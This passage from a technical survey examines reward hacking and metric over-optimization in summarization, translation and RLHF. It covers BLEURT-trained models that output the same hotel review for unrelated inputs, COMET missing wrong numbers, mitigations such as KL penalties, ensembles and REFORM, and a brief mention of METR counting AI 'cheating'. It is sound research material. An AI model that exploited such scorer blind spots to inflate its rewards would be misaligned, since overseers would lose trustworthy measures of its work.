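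The team also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts, because they added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

### The same curve with human judges and with ROUGE

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that people's ratings of a policy's summaries first rise and then fall as the policy is optimized further against a reward model. The OpenAI team trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, optimized policies against one of these models to different degrees, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries.

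Light optimization against the reward model produced better summaries. With further optimization, the summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually it tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. The early gains were substantial. People preferred summaries from the finished 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries.

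The OpenAI team also ran best-of-n with ROUGE and with three reward models, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The sampling method and the judges were the same for every scorer, so the comparison shows directly that a word-matching rule and a learned reward model can fail in the same way, though the reward model can take more optimization to fail. Paulus and colleagues had already shown that reinforcement learning on ROUGE could produce unreadable summaries.

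ROUGE also became less accurate without anyone optimizing against it. It matched human preferences in about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but in only about 50 percent, no better than guessing, for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. The reward models matched human preferences in 62 percent of comparisons between that policy's summaries. A metric can therefore stop working because the systems it measures have improved and no longer differ in the ways it detects.

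Stiennon and colleagues also used artificial summaries to look for blind spots in their reward models. In 84.6 percent of cases, their 1.3-billion-parameter model scored a post's title higher than the same title printed twice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in only 58.4 percent of cases, even though it agreed with people more often on real summaries.

### Translations with the wrong numbers

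Researchers can often see exactly which translation error a metric has missed, because the source sentence determines much of what a correct translation must contain. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this to examine COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained models to translate between German and English, drew 100 translations of each test sentence, and used different metrics to choose among them by MBR decoding.

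One German sentence reports that a musician named Green left his band in 1970. MBR decoding chose a clumsy translation with the right year when it used chrF++ as the metric, but a smoother one with the wrong year, 1980, when it used COMET. The team noticed several such errors in sentences for which most of the 100 sampled translations had the correct number.

They then searched all the chosen translations for numbers that did not match the source and checked the mismatches by hand, because a mismatch such as "15:00" for "3 pm" can be correct. After this check, 4.4 percent of numbers were wrong with BLEU as the metric, 4.6 percent with chrF++, 7.2 percent with a version of COMET fitted to direct assessments, and 16.6 percent with a version fitted to MQM scores. The more careful professional ratings behind MQM evidently did not prevent this error.

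The sampled translations contained more errors than a normal translation system would produce. Output from beam search, the usual method, matched the numbers in the source better than any of the MBR outputs did. But every metric was used to select from such samples, so poor samples alone can't explain why the translations selected with COMET were worse than those selected with BLEU.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made one small change at a time to correct human translations and measured how far the score fell, using the COMET version that had made fewer errors. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changing a person's name by 0.068, and changing a number by only 0.037. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A wrong number therefore lowered the score by less than the normal difference between two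 good translations, and a slightly better choice of words elsewhere could easily offset it.

This insensitivity remained when the team compared the altered texts with two human references instead of the 100 samples, so low-quality samples were not the reason for it either. All the penalties grew, but the penalty for altering nouns was still about five times the penalty for altering numbers.

An earlier test at WMT had suggested that COMET handled numbers well, because it mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with swapped numbers. Both results can be true. The two texts in that test differed only in the numbers, so even a tiny penalty was enough to rank them correctly. In a pool of 100 translations that differ in many ways, a translation with a wrong number can still get the top score if the penalty is too small to outweigh the other differences.

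To make COMET penalize wrong numbers and names more heavily, Amrhein and Sennrich corrupted numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered their ratings, and retrained the metric on these and about 640,000 original examples. When they lowered the ratings most, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of error in numbers and names than to the same changes in nouns. It still reacted too weakly when one digit replaced another.

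MBR decoding's choices improved less. The overlap between the numbers in the source and in the translation, where 100 is perfect, rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German to English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German. MBR decoding with BLEU had reached 93.9 and 91.4. Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that the retrained metric still could not beat the word-matching ones, although it did slightly better than chrF++ on numbers in translations into English. They suspect that the language model COMET is built on represents different numbers too similarly for retraining to separate them.

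Retraining changed the metric's average correlation with human ratings of translation systems by no more than 0.006. The correlation revealed neither the original flaw nor its partial repair, presumably because wrong numbers are rare in the systems' ordinary outputs.

### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

MBR decoding can only choose among translations the model already produces. Yan and colleagues gave the optimizer more freedom by changing the model's weights. They used minimum risk training to optimize metrics including BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it. The table shows how much scores for English to German had changed when each optimized metric peaked. A fall of more than 100 percent means a positive score became negative.

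| Metric optimized | Change in that metric (%) | BLEU (%) | COMET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +13.4 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −574.4 |

Training on COMET and training on BLEURT raised the optimized metric by similar amounts but had very different results. The model trained on BLEURT stopped translating. Of its 3,003 outputs for the test set, 689 were the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, and another 386 were that text with one letter capitalized. The model produced one of these two versions for 36 percent of the English sentences, whatever they were about.

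BLEURT gave this text high scores against almost any reference. It scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal translation*. They found others for BARTScore, where a German-to-English model produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!". The version of BARTScore that measures how well an output predicts the reference also had universal endings, which a system could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

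They trace the hotel text to a combination of two causes. The German-English training data contain many hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's developers had also generated much of its training data automatically from translation data, which may have taught the metric to tolerate such sentences. For BARTScore, the team blames the method itself, because repeated words are easy to predict and predictable text gets a high score. GPT-2 showed the same weakness when it assigned lower perplexity to repeated text.

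The collapse depended on the target language. When BLEURT guided translation into English, the other metrics stayed fairly stable, but they fell sharply for English to German and English to Chinese. This fits Shu and colleagues' earlier finding that training on BLEURT did no visible harm to translations from Japanese into English. A developer who had tested the metric only on translations into English could have concluded that it was safe to optimize.

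The 14.8 percent fall in BLEU after training on COMET is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved towards translations that have the right meaning but use different words from the reference, which BLEU penalizes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from other metrics, including one built on the same pretrained language model as COMET. Metrics that share a pretrained model tend to rise and fall together, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

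As a remedy, Yan and colleagues added the ordinary next-word loss to the training objective. This loss is low only if the model assigns a high probability to the words of the reference translation, which a model that writes about hotels regardless of the source cannot do. They also combined several metrics into one score. They report that both changes made training more robust and improved the translations.

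In work from 2026, reward models still rate some meaningless text highly. Scores computed by programs have similar problems. METR (June 2026) estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, called their time horizon. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

### Gains that do not come from the reward

A rising score may not mean that a model has learned what the score rewards. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system by reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

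Choshen and colleagues argue that the training made already probable words more probable. The model mostly samples such words, so a positive reward strengthens them even if they are not the best choices. The output distribution becomes more concentrated, an effect they call *peakiness*, and this can raise BLEU by itself.

The same mechanism makes it hard for a reward to promote a better word to which the model assigns a low probability. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, training moved the best word to first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second. When the real system's top-ranked word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

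*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the comparison both when the model trained further on data it had already trained on and when it had to adapt to text from a new domain. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
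| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No method gained much in the familiar domain, which may be why a constant reward had seemed as good as a real one to Choshen and colleagues. In the new domain, the constant reward concentrated the model's distribution more than any other method did but gained nothing, while informative rewards gained as much as 6.7 points. Subtracting the running average helped because it let the algorithm make below-average translations less probable.

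The reward therefore matters when the model still has something to learn from it. A small gain on familiar data could still come from peakiness, and a run with a constant reward is an easy way to check. However, Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU as both the reward and the test, so their gains show that the models learned to raise BLEU but not how much the translations improved.

These results may also help explain why years of training on BLEU produced few collapses like the one with BLEURT. A method that mostly makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely is unlikely to find a strange output that the metric overrates, whereas better optimization makes finding one more likely.

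### When raising a proxy can never do harm

A proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization if no change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy *unhackable*. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, this condition is very restrictive because, outside trivial cases, it requires the proxy and the true reward to rank all policies in the same order.

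A reward model could order every preference pair correctly and still be hackable, because it has the distances between answers wrong. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 0.2 and 1, and a proxy scores them 0, 0.8 and 1, which keeps them in the same order. A policy that gives the first and third answers half the time each averages 0.5 on both scales. Switching to a policy that always gives the second answer raises the proxy score to 0.8 but lowers the true value to 0.2.

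The result shows that a loss is possible, but not how large it will be or whether training will lead to it. In the example, an optimizer with no limits would end at the third answer, which is the best on both scales. The loss occurs if a KL penalty or a lack of good samples stops the policy before it gets there. For any real scorer, only measurements like those of Gao and colleagues can show how far a particular method can push a particular policy before the losses outweigh the gains.

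## Methods against over-optimization found in both fields

Developers can limit over-optimization by keeping a system close to its starting point, combining several scorers, or retraining a scorer on its own mistakes. Researchers have tried all three with both metrics and reward models. Human raters have judged the results mainly in summarization and translation, while tests with reward models have mostly used other models as judges.

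### Staying close to the starting point

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues kept their summaries readable by training on a weighted sum of two losses:

mixed loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × next-word loss.

Training on next-word loss as well as ROUGE penalizes a model for shifting probability towards broken fragments, even if the fragments score well on ROUGE. Compared with training on ROUGE alone, this mixed training lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where people rated its summaries best. On New York Times articles it lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.2 points (from 47.22 to 47.03), but nobody rated those summaries.

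Yan and colleagues used the same kind of sum when they trained a translation model on BLEURT. Weights of 0.4 or 0.6 on BLEURT gave the best results: BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable, while the metrics fitted to human ratings rose. Stopping BLEURT-only training before it collapsed gave larger gains on the fitted metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. Without human ratings of the translations, we cannot tell whether the weighted sum or early stopping produced better ones.

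RLHF uses the KL penalty for a similar purpose. The main difference is that the next-word loss pulls a model towards text that people wrote, while the KL penalty pulls it towards what the original model would have written, good or bad.

A KL penalty cannot correct a wrong score. If a reward model scores a false answer 1 point above a true one, the formula for the optimal policy shows that training with a penalty weight β of 1 multiplies the odds of the false answer over the true one by 2.7. With β at 10, it multiplies them by 1.1. A larger β reduces the shift towards the false answer but never reverses it, and it reduces useful shifts in the same way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the penalty as a last resort and recommends improving the reward instead. It adds that some recent large-scale training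 runs have succeeded without a KL penalty. One of its examples used rule-based rewards, which may leave fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model.

Staying near the original model may not even be the best use of a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested *reference resets*, which replace the frozen copy with the current policy at the start of each round of training. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after i rounds would be proportional to

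π₀(y|x) × e^(i × r/β),

which is also the optimum for the original frozen copy with the penalty weakened to β/i. In the experiments, weakening the penalty on this schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that each new copy holds the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. The route that training takes can therefore matter as well as the final distance. The paper reports its results in terms of a gold reward, so they do not show that people would prefer the outputs.

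### When a tiny distance allows a huge reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can reach a very high reward while its KL divergence from the original model is almost zero. This requires a *heavy-tailed* reward, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, so extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

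The proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the original model. In a small share of cases, c/t, it gives a response that scores above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. If the original model gives such responses with probability q, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / q).

The table works this out for c = 1 and two made-up reward distributions.

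| Original probability of a score above t | t | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 100 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With the light tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1 from the original policy however extreme the responses are, but with the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks as the policy turns to rarer and more extreme responses. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original cannot be much better than the original. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

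The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that this reward model scored unusually high. A policy that used the best string in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

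If reward models are usually light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, although their hopeful result assumes they are. The reward that policies gain by padding their answers is a plausible example. Metrics can also fail without heavy tails. BLEURT's scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, yet training on them produced the repeated hotel review.

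Developers could remove a heavy tail by limiting rewards to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Real profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent with limited rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Why averaging removes only some errors

An *ensemble* combines several scorers in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose answer A deserves 5 points and answer B deserves 4. All five scorers give A 5 points, but one gives B 7 while the other four give it 4. B's average is 4.6, so A still ranks higher.

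Now suppose all five scorers overrate B by 3 points because it contains a bulleted list. B's average is 7, and it wins. Using the median or the lowest score instead doesn't help, because both are also 7. Because the scorers agree perfectly, the wrong score also looks reliable.

Most real cases fall between these two. If each scorer's error has variance s² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of m scorers has an error variance of

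s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20 percent of a single scorer's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60 percent, and no number of scorers can bring it below 50 percent. Adding one scorer that errs differently can therefore reduce the variance more than adding several similar ones.

### Combining metrics in translation

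Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used human raters to test ensembles of metrics. They drew 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used one or more metrics to choose among them. Because metrics have different scales, they converted each metric's scores to ranks from 0 (best) to 127 and chose the translation with the lowest average rank.

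Raters marked errors under MQM for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. Each segment had only one rater, who judged all of its translations. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and uses no metric.

The most successful ensemble contained every metric whose license allows commercial use, including learned metrics such as MetricX and BLEURT and rule-based ones such as BLEU. Across all language pairs, the translations it selected had significantly lower error scores than greedy decoding, and it was the best method in every pair except English to Hindi. Choosing translations with a single metric generally brought no improvement over greedy decoding, and was significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair.

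For two of the language pairs, the paper also gives average error scores by type of text, where lower is better. The third column of scores is for an ensemble of two closely related metrics. MetricX without references first picked the best 32 translations, and MBR decoding with ordinary MetricX then chose among them.

| Text | Greedy | MetricX alone | Two MetricX versions | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
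| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English to German, Mastodon posts | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

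The mixed ensemble had lower error scores than greedy decoding on five of the seven types of text, while the ensemble of two MetricX versions had lower scores on only two. One would expect this if the two versions share many errors. But the ensembles also combine their metrics differently, and neither ensemble's difference from greedy decoding is statistically significant for any single type of text.

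One Chinese passage shows how a varied ensemble helps. A customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and decoding with XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, chose the same one. An ensemble of these two metrics would have made the same mistake. Two other metrics gave this translation low scores, and the larger ensembles chose a correct one.

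Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR decoding with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from fluency. Modern language models already write fluently, so a metric can improve fluency only a little, and its errors about meaning matter more. On the Chinese manuals, for example, using MetricX raised the accuracy part of the error score from 1.38 to 2.19, while using the mixed ensemble lowered it to 0.96.

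Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, but for training rather than selection. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT stopped the translation model from producing the same text over and over. The entropy of the outputs, which is higher when fewer of them are identical, was 6.58 with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with either ensemble. That matches the human references and is the highest possible value for 3,003 test sentences, reached when no two outputs are the same. Entropy does not measure whether the translations were correct. The other evidence came from metrics, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share.

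### Combining reward models

Developers often fine-tune all the reward models in an ensemble from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from the same version with ensembles made up of one reward model from each version.

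These reward models were all about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. This accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how the models would behave once a system optimized against them.

Bradley-Terry scores from different reward models have no common zero point, so the median or lowest score across several models is meaningless without an adjustment. The team therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The translation researchers solved a similar problem by using ranks.

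One experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models and compared the chosen summary with one from the original model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons on average. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90 percent for one whose members were pretrained separately. The method of combining scores made little difference, and a plain average usually did as well as more cautious rules.

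The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, but no human raters. Ensembles still did better than single models in PaLM 2's ratings, but these ratings showed more over-optimization after reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

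Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes that no ensemble had prevented. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in an assistant's training data, but in roughly half of the assistant's responses after reinforcement learning with the ensemble. The reward models therefore can't have learned to favor lists from a simple imbalance in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Summarizers trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gives a model fewer chances to be wrong.

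In each case, every member of the ensemble scored the change higher. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models disagree most about borderline cases. But training can lead a policy to produce outputs unlike any in the preference data, and all the models can make the same error on these.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are special cases of one formula:

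cautious reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For the scores 7, 4, 4, 4 and 4 with β at 1, it gives 4.21. A very large β gives the average, 4.6, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score, 4. Subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average is an approximation to the same formula. This makes the assumptions behind each rule clearer, but none of the rules can detect a shared error. If every scorer gives a 7, the formula returns 7 whatever the value of β.

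Other recent work has tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs, including one pretrained model with several output layers, small trainable additions to a shared model, and a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. These designs save a lot of computation, but their members normally share their pretraining, so they lack the variety in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

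*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) estimates uncertainty without relying on disagreement between reward models. It compares the internal representation of each new response with the average for the original model's responses, and subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance. The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a shift of 1 counts as ten standard deviations in a feature whose standard deviation is 0.1, but as half of one if the standard deviation is 2. This penalty could catch a sudden increase in lists even when every reward model scores them highly. Like the KL penalty, however, it also penalizes responses that are unusual because they are better.

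### Retraining on discovered failures

Developers can also look for outputs that a scorer gets wrong and add them to its training data. Metrics researchers have usually decided in advance which failure to correct, as Amrhein and Sennrich did when they retrained COMET on examples of wrong numbers and names. Kovacs and colleagues propose a broader approach, in which developers collect the translations that MBR decoding chooses, have people mark the errors, and train a new metric on the results. Because this would be expensive and the new metric might work only for the translation system and metric that produced the data, they also suggest adversarial training, in which one model learns to produce outputs that the metric scores too highly while the metric learns to recognize them. They did not test either method.

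Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested a related method, called REFORM, on reward models. It uses the reward model to find its own failures, so developers don't need to know in advance what to look for. The method first selects the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these most influence what a reward model learns.

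For each selected pair, REFORM tries to generate a good response that the reward model scores too low. A policy trained on the human preferences proposes likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that most reduces the reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To generate a bad response that scores too high, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a new good response only if the reward model scores it below the rejected response in the original pair, and a new bad response only if it scores above the preferred one. Pathmanathan and Huang then add the corrected pairs to the data and retrain the reward model.

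REFORM was tested on two safety preference data sets and compared with RRM, an earlier method that creates extra pairs from responses already in the data set. Accuracy was measured on 512 unaltered test pairs per data set.

| | Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Pairs with REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Pairs with RRM | 340,296 | 591,256 |
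| Accuracy of the original reward model | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy with REFORM | 62.69% | 67.01% |

REFORM adds about 10 percent to the data, while RRM makes the data set eight times as large. Two new responses for each selected pair would produce exactly this 10 percent increase, so either nearly every attempt found a failure or the counts include responses that the method later discarded. One loss in accuracy amounts to about three test pairs and the other to about nine, too few to distinguish from chance.

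To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter test responses by adding padding, capitalizing or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary or RRM-trained ones, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization. People labeled the original responses, but the test relies on those labels still being correct after the alterations.

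Gemini rated policies trained with REFORM's reward model as slightly less harmful, and their text was about as readable as measured by GPT-2's perplexity, though perplexity can be lower for repetitive text. Again, no human raters compared the policies. The optimization was also mild, with best-of-n limited to 16 responses and reinforcement learning stopped early. The results therefore can't show whether a retrained reward model would hold up under the stronger optimization that made gold scores fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

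The labels for the new pairs may also be wrong, because REFORM treats a response as good if a policy trained on good responses wrote it. If that policy has learned to make confident false claims, the method can label one as good and train the reward model to score it higher. Pathmanathan and Huang recommend a further round of human labeling to improve the data, but they left it out of their experiments because of the cost. They don't claim that the method finds every failure, and a policy trained against the new reward model may find others.

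## Using related scores for both training and evaluation

After optimizing a system against a scorer, developers still have to find out whether the system improved. Many of them measure this with the same scorer or a close relative. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this *metric interference*. Normally a metric M scores an output h(x) that the system produced without any metric's help. Under interference, the output already depends on a metric M′:

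score = M(x, h(x; M′), r),

where x is the source text and r the reference. M′ can be M itself or another metric that shares some of its errors.

Interference is *direct* when a metric is used to choose the final output, as in MBR decoding. It is *indirect* when a metric has influenced the system's weights, either because it was used to select training data or because it served as a reward. RLHF involves indirect interference if developers evaluate the policy with the reward model or a related scorer.

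### What interference does to translation scores

To study the indirect kind, Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples either at random or by taking those with the highest scores on one of three quality-estimation metrics. These were MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi (a relative of COMET that needs no reference), and the examples chosen with each were largely different. The table shows the trained models' scores for English-to-Chinese translation.

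| Examples selected by | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.70 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 24.16 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gave its best score to the model whose examples it had selected. Filtering probably helped, since 25 of 27 scores (three filters on nine metrics) were better than with random examples. But the learned metrics can't show which filter is best, because each is biased toward the examples it selected. BLEU and chrF, which weren't used for selection, were both highest with CometKiwi's examples.

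To study direct interference, the team drew 20 candidate translations per sentence from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and chose among them by MBR decoding with different metrics.

| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
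| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

For one language pair, MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points, while chrF fell by 3.5 and BLEU by 4.3. According to an earlier study, a COMET gain of this size would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high when COMET was also used to choose the translations. BLEURT, which is also a learned metric, fell slightly. For the other three language pairs, however, all the learned metrics moved in the same direction.

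The effect is uneven across individual translations, which can't be seen from the averages. When the team compared greedy translations from a 70-billion-parameter Tower model with those from the smaller one, COMET and chrF agreed on which was better in more than 70 percent of cases. When they compared COMET-based decoding with greedy decoding, the metrics still agreed in about 63 percent of cases, but in another 33 percent COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a minority of translations causes the disagreement between the metrics' averages.

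### Why a different metric may not help

Researchers who know about the problem usually evaluate with a metric they did not optimize. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes.

In the earlier example, a score is true quality plus an equally large random error, and the best-scoring of 10 responses has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. A second scorer whose errors are independent of the first's would give this response 1.09 on average, which is correct. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer would give it 1.63 on average. A rival system with a true quality of 1.3 that was not optimized against either scorer would then lose the comparison, although it is better.

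Translation metrics are likely to make similar mistakes because their developers fit many of them to the same WMT ratings and use similar architectures. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations, though some of this correlation reflects real differences in quality. Decoding with BLEURT also distorted the relation between COMET and chrF, but less than decoding with COMET did.

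Kovacs and colleagues tested the usual practice against human ratings, which they say nobody had done before. In all four cases where raters found the translations chosen by a single metric significantly worse than greedy ones, other learned metrics had scored them significantly better. In the clearest case, human raters considered translations chosen by the reference-free version of MetricX worse than greedy ones, but six other learned metrics scored them higher, including three versions of CometKiwi and two of XCOMET.

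COMET, BLEURT and the word-matching metrics scored these translations lower than greedy ones. A developer who evaluated with COMET would have reached the right conclusion, but one who used XCOMET would have reached the wrong one. Without human ratings, neither could have known which metric to trust.

A prominent case comes from the 2024 WMT translation competition, where one entry used the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 model and chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. It came first on all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The organizers' automatic ranking combined MetricX with CometKiwi and did not use COMET, so the entry led on metrics that were not directly used to choose its translations. Some of its lead may have been real, because Tower-v2 was a strong translation model even without MBR decoding.

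### What a fall in word overlap means

The drop in BLEU and chrF does not prove that COMET-based decoding makes translations worse, because a correct translation in unusual words also loses overlap with the reference. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-matching metrics may be biased against translations chosen by learned metrics, and they leave open how much of the disagreement comes from this bias. They had no human ratings for the translations in the decoding table.

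Kovacs and colleagues found that decoding with MetricX lowered average BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1. In their human ratings, single-metric decoding in general made translations less accurate for most language pairs, so paraphrase can't explain the whole drop. But an ensemble with no word-matching metrics lowered BLEU only to about 24.0. In the detailed results for English to German and Chinese to English, raters gave its translations lower error scores than greedy ones on six of seven types of text. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, and the BLEU averages cover more languages than the ratings. Still, a moderate loss of overlap seems compatible with equally good or slightly better translations, while a large loss is a reason to pay for human ratings.

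Decoding with COMET alone had no clear effect on quality in the same study. Its error scores were lower than those of greedy decoding on three of the seven types of text and higher on the other four.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a way to keep using a metric after it has interfered. Their method, MintAdjust, learns what the metric would normally give a translation, judging by the scores of other metrics. It needs no human ratings:

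1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use the interfering metric.
2. Score each translation with the interfering metric and with several others.
3. Train a model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
4. In the evaluation, replace the interfering metric's scores with these predictions.

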